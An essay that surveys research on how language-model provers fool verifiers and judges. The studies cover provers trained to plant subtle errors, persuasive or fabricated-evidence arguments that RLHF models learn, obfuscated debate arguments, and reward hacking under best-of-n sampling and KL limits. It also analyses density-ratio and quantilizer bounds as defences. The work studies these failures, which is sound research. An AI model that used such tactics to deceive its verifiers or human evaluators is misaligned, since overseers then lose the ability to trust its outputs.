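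Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, provide indirect evidence that perplexity is not the main factor in model judges' decisions. They gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, out of ten. They compared how often each judge chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear bias. If models still find their own text more predictable, and predictability mostly decided their judgments, nearly all of them should have favoured their own answers.

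### What a low-perplexity rule rewards

Even a modest preference for predictable text in the judge complicates a perplexity cut-off, because the filter and the judge then both push the prover toward predictable arguments. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of false arguments whose perplexity is below the cut-off and 10% of those above it. If a prover ignores perplexity and half of its false arguments fall on each side, the judge accepts 20% of them.

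Now the developer adds a filter. If the prover doesn't change, the filter rejects half of its arguments and the judge accepts 30% of the rest, or 15% overall. But if the prover learns to keep every argument below the cut-off, the judge accepts 30% overall, because adapting to the filter has led the prover to write in the way that works best on this judge.

The filter doesn't make the worst case worse, because removing texts from the threat set cannot create a new successful attack. A prover that knew about the judge's preference could have reached 30% without the filter. The filter harms developers who face provers that would not otherwise have found the preference, including provers in their own training runs. Penalizing perplexity during training would have a similar effect, since it pushes every argument, true or false, towards text that the judge tends to accept.

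The choice of reference model affects how closely the two pressures align. If the judge is also the reference model, the filter selects exactly the text to which the judge assigns high probability. A different reference model would weaken this connection but probably not remove it, since language models learn from much of the same text. If the only aim is to exclude gibberish, a table of pair counts, like that of Boreiko and colleagues, might be better. With a very loose cut-off, it would also leave ordinary writers free to vary their style.

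With a strict cut-off, the filter could reject more answers from some honest provers, such as the students whose exam answers Mao and colleagues collected. A judge that favors predictable text might then underrate the answers that passed.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds a particular answer unusually predictable. A developer can also test for the problem by grouping known false arguments by perplexity and measuring the false acceptance rate in each group. If the rate rises as perplexity falls, a single rate for all the arguments that pass the filter will be too low, because a prover under pressure to pass will shift towards the low-perplexity arguments that the judge most often wrongly accepts.

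## Fluent false arguments that verifiers accept

Even if a filter removes gibberish and a rule about content removes near-empty answers, a prover can still write a complete, ordinary-looking argument for a wrong answer. It can include one wrong step, surround a wrong solution with rhetoric, misreport the evidence, leave some of it out, or write an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw. Each needs a different check, and measuring how natural the text looks rarely helps.

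### One wrong step

A coat costs 80 dollars. A shop takes 20% off, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. A prover might give this solution for the final price:

> The first discount is 20% and the second is 10%, so the shop takes off 30% in total. Thirty per cent of 80 dollars is 24 dollars. The coat now costs 80 − 24 = 56 dollars.

The correct price is $57.60, because the second discount applies to $64, not $80. The prover's only mistake is adding the percentages.

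A filter that counts pairs of adjacent tokens would pass the solution, since every pair in it is common. A stronger reference model that scores the solution without the problem would also pass it, because two discounts on the same original price do add up to 30%. If given the problem, a capable reference model might assign this mistake a probability of only 2%. But the mistake would still raise the perplexity too little to stand out from honest text, even in a 20-token window, like the false step in the earlier invented example.

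A person who judged only whether the solution looked normal would find nothing wrong and might make the same mistake. A small discriminator trained on style would also miss the error, because the wording matches that of a correct solution. A test that calculated the price would catch it, but that test would itself be a verifier.

A limit on the prover's whole distribution works slightly better. If the honest prover makes this mistake 2% of the time and an adversary always makes it, in the same words, the density ratio is 50. A strict enough limit would exclude that adversary but still admit one that made the mistake somewhat more often than the honest prover.

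### The errors that survived training

Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier against each other for several rounds, and the errors in wrong solutions that still earned high scores generally became smaller. Both models were from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers, and the researchers added 100,000 examples from ChatGPT. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

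In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, then trained the prover by reinforcement learning. One model played both prover roles, with instructions either to solve the problem honestly or to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer. Both prover and verifier restarted from their original weights every round, so the rounds differed only in the verifier's training data, to which the researchers added solutions from earlier provers.

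The main reward put being convincing first. For a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role, let $V'$ be a solution's verifier score minus the batch average. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The honest prover was supposed to write correct solutions and the deceptive prover wrong ones. The deceptive prover earned −1 for a correct solution and also for a wrong one that convinced the verifier less than average, so it gained nothing from errors that the verifier spotted easily.

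Kirchner and colleagues also tested a reward that put correctness first: a solution earned its verifier score if it fitted the prover's role and a fixed penalty otherwise. The deceptive prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing. The small discriminator, which was close to guessing by the last round under the main reward, could tell these provers apart throughout training. The deceptive prover also needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1. The researchers suspect that the verifier had learned to recognise each prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. If so, keeping the deceptive text close to the honest text both limits the attack and removes an easy cue that would otherwise distract the verifier from the content.

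To measure how subtle the errors were, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of short portions of each deceptive solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low. Most of each solution had become sound, though GPT-4 could still find a flawed portion. An early solution about lemonade sales speculated about the seller's relatives and fate. The faulty paint solution came from late in round 3, but so did a firewood solution that subtracted 11 from 28 to get 14 and divided 70 by 75 to get 16.67. The firewood solution also earned a high verifier score.

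Only weak evidence suggests that people found the later errors harder to spot. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They correctly classified a fairly high share of the deceptive ones, but that share fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, though practice should have had the opposite effect.

The evidence on honest solutions is stronger. In the main study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate on solutions from later rounds. When Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded a prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible and people judged them less accurately. A naturalness constraint could therefore exclude correct arguments from a capable prover not trained to write clearly.

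### How well the trained verifiers resisted other attacks

The same model played both roles in training, which might have limited the deceptive prover. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to attack the finished verifiers. One used the main reward, one used the reward that put correctness first, and one was rewarded only for a high verifier score.

All three attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for 8,000 training steps in the rounds after the initial one. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. Size helped only up to a point, because a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to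 itself.

These results show that attacks became harder, but they don't show that the verifiers were sound. The attacking provers all learned by trial and error from a sensible starting point, so their text probably stayed fairly ordinary. Kirchner and colleagues didn't try programs that search for strange strings.

### Rhetoric around a wrong solution

A prover can also add reasons to trust a wrong solution without changing the solution itself. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of persuasion on 14 model judges, including flattery, requests for sympathy, and appeals to an expert's approval or the judge's past decisions. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics collections, and people checked that each had a traceable line of reasoning. The judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasive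 sentences.

An appeal to past decisions produced the largest increase from a single technique among the four judges with detailed results. It raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave on competition problems by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. That percentage is a relative change in score, so it doesn't measure how many more wrong solutions the judge would accept. Hwang and colleagues count any increase, however small, as a successful attack. By that measure, the techniques succeeded with GPT-4o in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem collection, and they lowered the scores it gave in the other 28. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six collections.

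More worryingly, the same four judges gave wrong solutions without any rhetoric average scores of 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5. Some of this may be fair partial credit, since a solution with one error can contain a lot of correct work. But a developer who accepted everything scored above 3 would have accepted many of these wrong solutions.

Combining two techniques had more effect than using one. The most effective pair raised the scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, by 6–11%. Telling that judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others, and asking it to explain its reasoning tended to increase the effect.

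Fluent false arguments that praise the grader may be the easiest for a naturalness constraint to exclude. Such praise has ordinary perplexity, but honest mathematical solutions rarely contain it. A simple test for sentences addressed to the grader would separate a prover that uses praise from an honest one, though it would do nothing about the wrong solution itself.

### Explanations that sound plausible

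An argument can mislead a judge without any appeal of this sort. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Fourteen judges assessed 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones from GPT-5.4 mini, seeing each answer with and without supporting text.

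Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. A plain justification lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, step-by-step reasoning by 13.8, and deliberately persuasive arguments by 12.5. The false acceptance rate rose from about 58% to about 70%, and persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than plain justifications did. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might change the results.

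Cai and colleagues wrote persuasive arguments with 41 techniques, and three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added. These ratings had zero correlation with how much each technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats received the highest rating and lowered rejection by 15.2 points, while packing the argument with information received the lowest and lowered it by 14.4 points.

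Explanations also made the judges more willing to accept correct answers. Signal detection theory separates a general willingness to say yes from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. Let $r_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $r_c$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$d' = z(r_w) - z(r_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(r_w) + z(r_c)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more willingness to accept. With plain justifications, the average $r_w$ fell from 42.4% to 29.7% and the average $r_c$ from 23.3% to 12.6%. At these averages, $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84, while $d'$ changes only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues' own analysis, judge by judge, likewise found a clear shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discrimination.

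If explanations only make a judge more lenient, a developer can partly compensate with a stricter standard. Telling ten of the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter compared with showing them persuasive arguments without that instruction, though the rate fell slightly for one judge. Even with a perfect correction for leniency, these judges would be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

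Cai and colleagues also measured the perplexity of each type of explanation under GPT-2, including two types that gave the answer no real support.

| Text shown with the answer | Average perplexity | Average change in $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain justification | 45 | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | about 60 | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about another question | 53 | +0.95 |
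| Generic text about examining the image | 32 | +0.08 |

Perplexity can't separate the misleading explanations from the harmless ones here. The generic text was the most predictable and made judges slightly stricter. Reasoning about a different question had almost the same perplexity as reasoning about the question being judged, but the opposite effect on the judges. The effect seems to depend on whether the explanation supports this particular answer, as any serious argument must.

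Being able to answer a question only partly protected the judges from persuasive arguments for wrong answers. On 70 easier questions, the judges gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions, but only 77% when the answers came with a persuasive argument.

The problem also occurs outside questions about images. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges of web-browsing agents accept more failed tasks as successful when the agent's written reasoning misrepresents what happened.

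### Evidence that is false or missing

People also accept false accounts of evidence, and a model can learn to write them without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers usually use an automatic reward that imitates these ratings, so that people don't have to rate every output.

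Wen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers after seeing the model's answer and argument. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which was too long to read carefully in that time. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

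| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues' summary gives the increases in false acceptances as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases. The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved.

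The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests the imperfect reward was the cause. Both models are old and small by current standards, and the time limits were tight, so the effect may differ in size in other settings.

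The reading model had invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason to agree. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject it. The causal fallacies became less obvious too.

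The programming model learned to pass the kind of checks that people perform. Its reward required a program to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all the evaluators' tests. They also tended to have fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than wrong programs from before RLHF, which made their errors harder to find by reading. A limit on how far the code could depart from ordinary, readable programs might have helped, but it would have done little about the arguments in the reading task, which had become more coherent.

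A program could catch invented quotations by searching the passage for them, but not selective omission. Wen and colleagues found that their models sometimes supported a wrong answer with real fragments of the passage, chosen to suit it. Suppose a question asks whether a character trusts her brother. In one scene she lends him money, and in a later one she pays someone to follow him. An argument that quotes only the loan may contain nothing false about the story until its conclusion that she trusts him.

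Giving the reference model the passage could make things worse, because a language model assigns high probability to text copied from its input. The one-sided quotation would then score as more natural than an honest summary that covered both scenes in new words. To catch the omission, a verifier has to learn about the second scene, either by reading the whole passage or by having someone else point the scene out.

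### When nobody can find the flaw

In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. An honest opponent could quote the missing scene about the brother or point to the wrong percentage in the coat problem. The judge would then have to check only one step, but this works only if the opponent can find the flaw.

Researchers who tested debate with human debaters on physics questions found that the honest debater often could not refute a false argument. The dishonest debater could break a false claim into many smaller claims, knowing that at least one had to be false but not which one. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not locate the error either. Debate researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

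For example, suppose two debaters are arguing about whether a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater picks a value $X$ below the number's square root and claims that the number has no prime factor up to $X$ and none between $X$ and the square root. If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater can quickly check that it isn't, so she knows one of the claims is false. But if she could always tell which, she could keep halving the range until she found a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

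A judge could reasonably distrust this argument because factors are known to be hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign. They were long and depended on every step, but the same was true of some honest arguments. The dishonest debater could also respond with the same objection, insisting that the honest argument must contain an error that he couldn't locate.

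Checking whether each step looks natural doesn't help, because doubt about the whole argument can be spread over many steps. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 200 ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Someone who knows that the number is not prime, but has no idea where its smaller factor lies, would be certain that one of the claims is false, yet would give each a 199 in 200 chance of being true. If the reference model scores the claims separately with the same probabilities, each has a surprisal of only 0.005 nats.

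An honest argument could have exactly the same scores. If each of its 200 steps has an independent 1 in 200 chance of error, the probability that all of them are correct is about 37%. For the false argument, that probability is zero. The difference comes from how the steps depend on one another, which separate scores don't reflect. A reference model that scored the steps together could in principle detect the difference, but only if it could determine that the number was not prime, which is the question in dispute.

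Random checks are also inefficient. If one of an argument's 200 steps is false and the verifier checks 20 at random, it selects the false one only 10% of the time, and it must still recognise the error. A developer could instead accept only arguments short enough for the verifier to check in full. The verifier would then not have to choose which steps to check, but this rule would also reject correct answers that have no short justification.

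It is uncertain how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. The experiments covered a limited set of physics questions, and the researchers didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. A trained model might also be better or worse than people at making these arguments.

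## Limiting how far the prover may depart from honest text

A test of the text alone can't exclude the 56-dollar solution to the coat problem without also rejecting an occasional honest mistake. A limit on the prover's whole distribution can stop an adversary from writing that solution much more often than the honest prover does. How well this works depends on whether the limit caps the density ratio for every text or only on average.

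### The density-ratio guarantee

For a given problem, let $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$ be the probabilities of the text $z$ under the honest prover and the adversary. Suppose the density ratio never exceeds $k$:

$$Q(z) \le k\,P(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Let $F$ be the set of texts that argue for a wrong answer and that the verifier accepts. Adding up the inequality over $F$ gives

$$Q(F) = \sum_{z \in F} Q(z) \;\le\; k \sum_{z \in F} P(z) = k\,P(F).$$

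So the adversary's false acceptance rate is at most $k$ times the honest prover's. The proof still works if the verifier is randomized, with each term multiplied by the probability that the verifier accepts that text.

The proof needs no assumptions about how the verifier works or which texts fool it. If the honest prover makes the coat mistake 2% of the time and the verifier always accepts it, an adversary with a limit of $k = 5$ can fool the verifier with that mistake at most 10% of the time.

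An adversary can reach this bound. The earlier attacker, who submitted only the honest prover's wrong solutions, raised the false acceptance rate from 2% to 20%. If the honest prover has a 10% chance of being wrong on each problem, discarding its correct solutions makes each wrong one exactly ten times as probable.

The bound is only useful if the honest rate is small, and measuring a small rate requires checking many arguments. If a developer checks 3,000 honest arguments and finds no false acceptances, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. With $k = 100$, the developer could then promise a rate of at most 10%.

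### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with this property in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, explains that an agent that maximises a stated goal may do harm if the goal leaves something out. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might do so even if it caused a crash.

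A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as what people usually do. It ranks the actions by the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times as probable as it was under the base distribution. In general, the density ratio between the new distribution and the base distribution is at most $1/q$.

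*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems. If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of $c$, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $c/q$. No other strategy with the same maximum ratio does better on the stated goal. A strategy with a higher maximum ratio has a worse guarantee, because all of the hidden cost might fall on the action whose probability it raised most.

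This guarantee requires a limit on how beneficial the hidden effects can be. Otherwise the base distribution might look acceptable on average only because of a few extremely good actions, which the quantilizer could drop. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. False acceptances always meet the requirement, since an argument's loss is 1 if the verifier wrongly accepts it and 0 otherwise.

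Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using human demonstrations as the base. In all three, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the flawed goal. Only one quantilizer, in a task with a hopping robot, was clearly better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for a pinball game, one of those two. Limiting the damage from a flawed goal evidently doesn't ensure that pursuing it is worthwhile.

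In the verifier setting, the quantilizer can also be the attacker. Suppose it ranks honest texts by putting those that fool the verifier first. If such texts make up 1% of honest output and $q$ is 0.1, it picks one of them 10% of the time, which is the most that a ratio limit of 10 allows.

### Choosing the best of many honest samples

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple approximation to a quantilizer that samples a language model $n$ times and keeps the best output. Let $u$ be an output's rank among everything the model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the chosen output's rank as $n u^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single sample, so choosing the best of $n$ samples makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. The same limit holds for any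 other way of choosing among the samples, because a text $z$ can be chosen only if it is sampled, and the chance of that is at most $nP(z)$, where $P(z)$ is the probability that a single sample is $z$.

If the honest prover writes a fooling argument once in a million attempts, an adversary who chooses from 1,000 samples succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. If the honest prover writes one once in a thousand attempts, the bound is 100% and says nothing. The actual chance that at least one of the 1,000 samples fools the verifier is

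$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

With 100 samples it is about 10%. Picking at random from the best $m$ samples, instead of taking the best one, lowers the ratio limit from $n$ to $n/m$.

The same problem can arise without an adversary when developers use a verifier to choose among a model's own solutions, as they often do. In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier from the GPT-3 family on sampled solutions to grade-school problems. At test time, they submitted the solution that the verifier scored highest. Performance improved as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

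The turning point of 400 comes from one small verifier from 2021 and probably doesn't carry over to current ones. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a small verifier worked well with a large solution-writing model, and suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues. Kirchner and colleagues later tested their verifiers with best-of-$n$ selection, among other tests, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect honest solutions in each batch.

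### Sampling until something passes

A developer can also keep sampling until the verifier accepts a solution. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check its outputs. The paper used a larger set of hidden tests to determine whether the accepted programs were correct.

More attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling, even with unlimited computing. For some weak models, that ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

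Stroebl and colleagues also gave a reward of 1 for a correct program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was larger than the reward, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

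Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for one problem. Let the prover be right with probability $p$, and let the verifier accept correct solutions with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Then $a = \tau p$ is the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and $s = a + f(1-p)$ is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the developer draws $N$ independent samples and submits a random accepted one, the chance of submitting a correct solution is

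$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Suppose $p = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$. Then $a = 0.27$ and $s = 0.41$, so the success rate cannot exceed $0.27/0.41$, or about 66%. With ten samples, at least one is correct 97% of the time, but the developer submits a correct one only 65% of the time.

Choosing at random among accepted solutions is a form of quantilization, with $q$ equal to the acceptance rate $s$. In the example, as the developer draws more samples, the density ratio approaches but never exceeds $1/0.41$, or about 2.4. A single honest sample is wrong but accepted 14% of the time, so the developer eventually submits a wrong solution on about 2.4 times as many problems, or 34%.

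Choosing the highest-scoring solution has no such fixed limit, because drawing more samples pushes the choice further towards the top of the score range. Iyengar shows that accuracy then approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the average among accepted solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the solution with the highest combined score from several verifiers reached 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when model judges chose. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

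Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to the competition problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote over nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers on these problems from 50.7% to 53.4%, but cut it by a quarter on the science questions.

The honest false acceptance rate also changes with the prover. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the unit tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an older small model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the low ceilings that Stroebl and colleagues found for weak models. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, the weak one is right 10% of the time, and correct programs always pass, then about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with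 12% of the weak model's, because the weak model writes many more wrong programs. But $P(F)$, the rate in the density-ratio guarantee, is higher for the strong model, at 3.1% compared with 1.4%, so a developer who upgrades the honest prover should measure it again.

### What a KL limit allows

If the density ratio is at most $k$ on every text, the KL divergence is at most $\log k$. A limit on KL divergence doesn't limit the ratio, however, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio and can stay moderate even if the ratio is enormous on some texts.

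Suppose the honest false acceptance rate is $p$ and the adversary wants to raise it to $r$. The cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every text in $F$ by the same factor and reduce all the others in proportion. This costs

$$D = r\log\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a ratio limit of $e^7$, about 1,100, allows a false acceptance rate of about 0.11%, while a KL limit of 7 nats allows about 56%. The adversary reaches 56% by making each fooling text about 560,000 times as probable as before. The log ratio is 13.2 nats for those texts and slightly negative for the others, so its average over the adversary's outputs is 7 nats.

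| Honest false acceptance rate | Highest rate with a ratio limit of $e^7$ | Highest rate with a KL limit of 7 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.11% | 56% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00011% | 37% |

Making the honest prover a thousand times safer reduces the first bound by the same factor but lowers the second only from 56% to 37%. Keeping the adversary's rate below 1% with a KL limit of 7 nats would require an honest rate of about $10^{-306}$.

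These are the worst cases that a KL limit permits, and a real adversary may do much less. Choosing the best of $n$ samples has a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. At an honest rate of one in a million, a KL limit of 5.9 nats permits a false acceptance rate of 48%, but choosing among 1,000 samples can raise the rate to at most 0.1%. A developer who knows the number of samples should therefore report it, because it gives a much tighter bound than the KL divergence.

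### Heavy-tailed errors

KL limits are nonetheless common in training. Developers typically reward a model with a learned score and subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined whether this penalty protects against errors in the score.

They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an output and $X$ is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Their main theorem is that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, its average in these models stays close to the starting model's, and the apparent improvement is all error.

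Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t$ above 1, so that its average is 2. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs and average 2,000. A model that produces them in 1% of outputs raises the average error to about 22, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in one output per 100,000, the average error is again about 22, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

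A density-ratio limit would block both strategies, since they need ratios of 10,000 and 10 million. Because the error in this example is never negative, a ratio limit of $k$ keeps the average error at or below $2k$.

If the score is light-tailed, a small KL divergence implies a small change in the average score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average quality of the best model without bound if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

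It is a strong assumption that errors in the score are independent of answer quality. If large errors occurred only on answers of middling quality, selecting for a very high score would mostly find middling answers with large errors, even if the errors were light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why earlier researchers saw quality fall as they optimised a learned score.

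To see whether real scores are heavy-tailed, they examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token strings with very high scores. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, or roughly 10 nats of surprisal per token, similar to the gibberish in the earlier invented example. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This attack would therefore have gained too little to justify the divergence, though a better search might find higher scores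 or more probable text.

The heavy-tail theorem applies to a prover whose reward is an unbounded score. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a bounded reward, which Kwa and colleagues note prevents the failure. If honest text leads to false acceptance one time in a million, a KL limit of 0.00015 nats allows a false acceptance rate of only about 0.005%. The theorem becomes relevant again if some false acceptances do far more damage than others, because an adversary could raise the expected damage by concentrating on a few extreme cases.

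### When the reference is only an imitation

So far $P$ has been the honest prover itself, but in practice a developer may have only a model trained to imitate honest writers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a prover can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people the model imitates.

Suppose an honest writer never makes a particular false argument, but a model trained to imitate the writer makes it once in a thousand attempts because its training data couldn't rule it out. The KL divergence from the honest writer to the model is only 0.001 nats, so the model looks like an excellent imitation by the usual standard. An adversary that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the honest writer.

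A ratio limit relative to the imitation has the same weakness. The developer can restore the guarantee by sampling from the imitation and using the false acceptance rate on those samples in place of the honest writer's rate. But this covers only problems like those in the sample, and Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about new situations.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event first occurs, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, this predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary hypothesis, so data from that period cannot favour one over the other. If the added condition took 20 bits to describe, the imitator would give this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary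 one. An agent could wait for the event and then maximise reward indefinitely, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

A real description would take more than 20 bits, but its length doesn't grow with the time the agent spends maximising reward. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly as data is added, so a developer can't rely on more data to make a loose KL limit safe.

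They looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation and earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies and served as the reference model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, each of which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL cost came in the first few turns, because Mixtral assigned high probability to continued silence once it had begun. With 10 nats, the agent also tended toward silence, but less consistently. A model judge preferred Mixtral's original teacher in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

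Cohen and colleagues point out that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data contains a teacher who behaves like this. The agent was therefore probably much further from real teachers than from the model trained on their writing.

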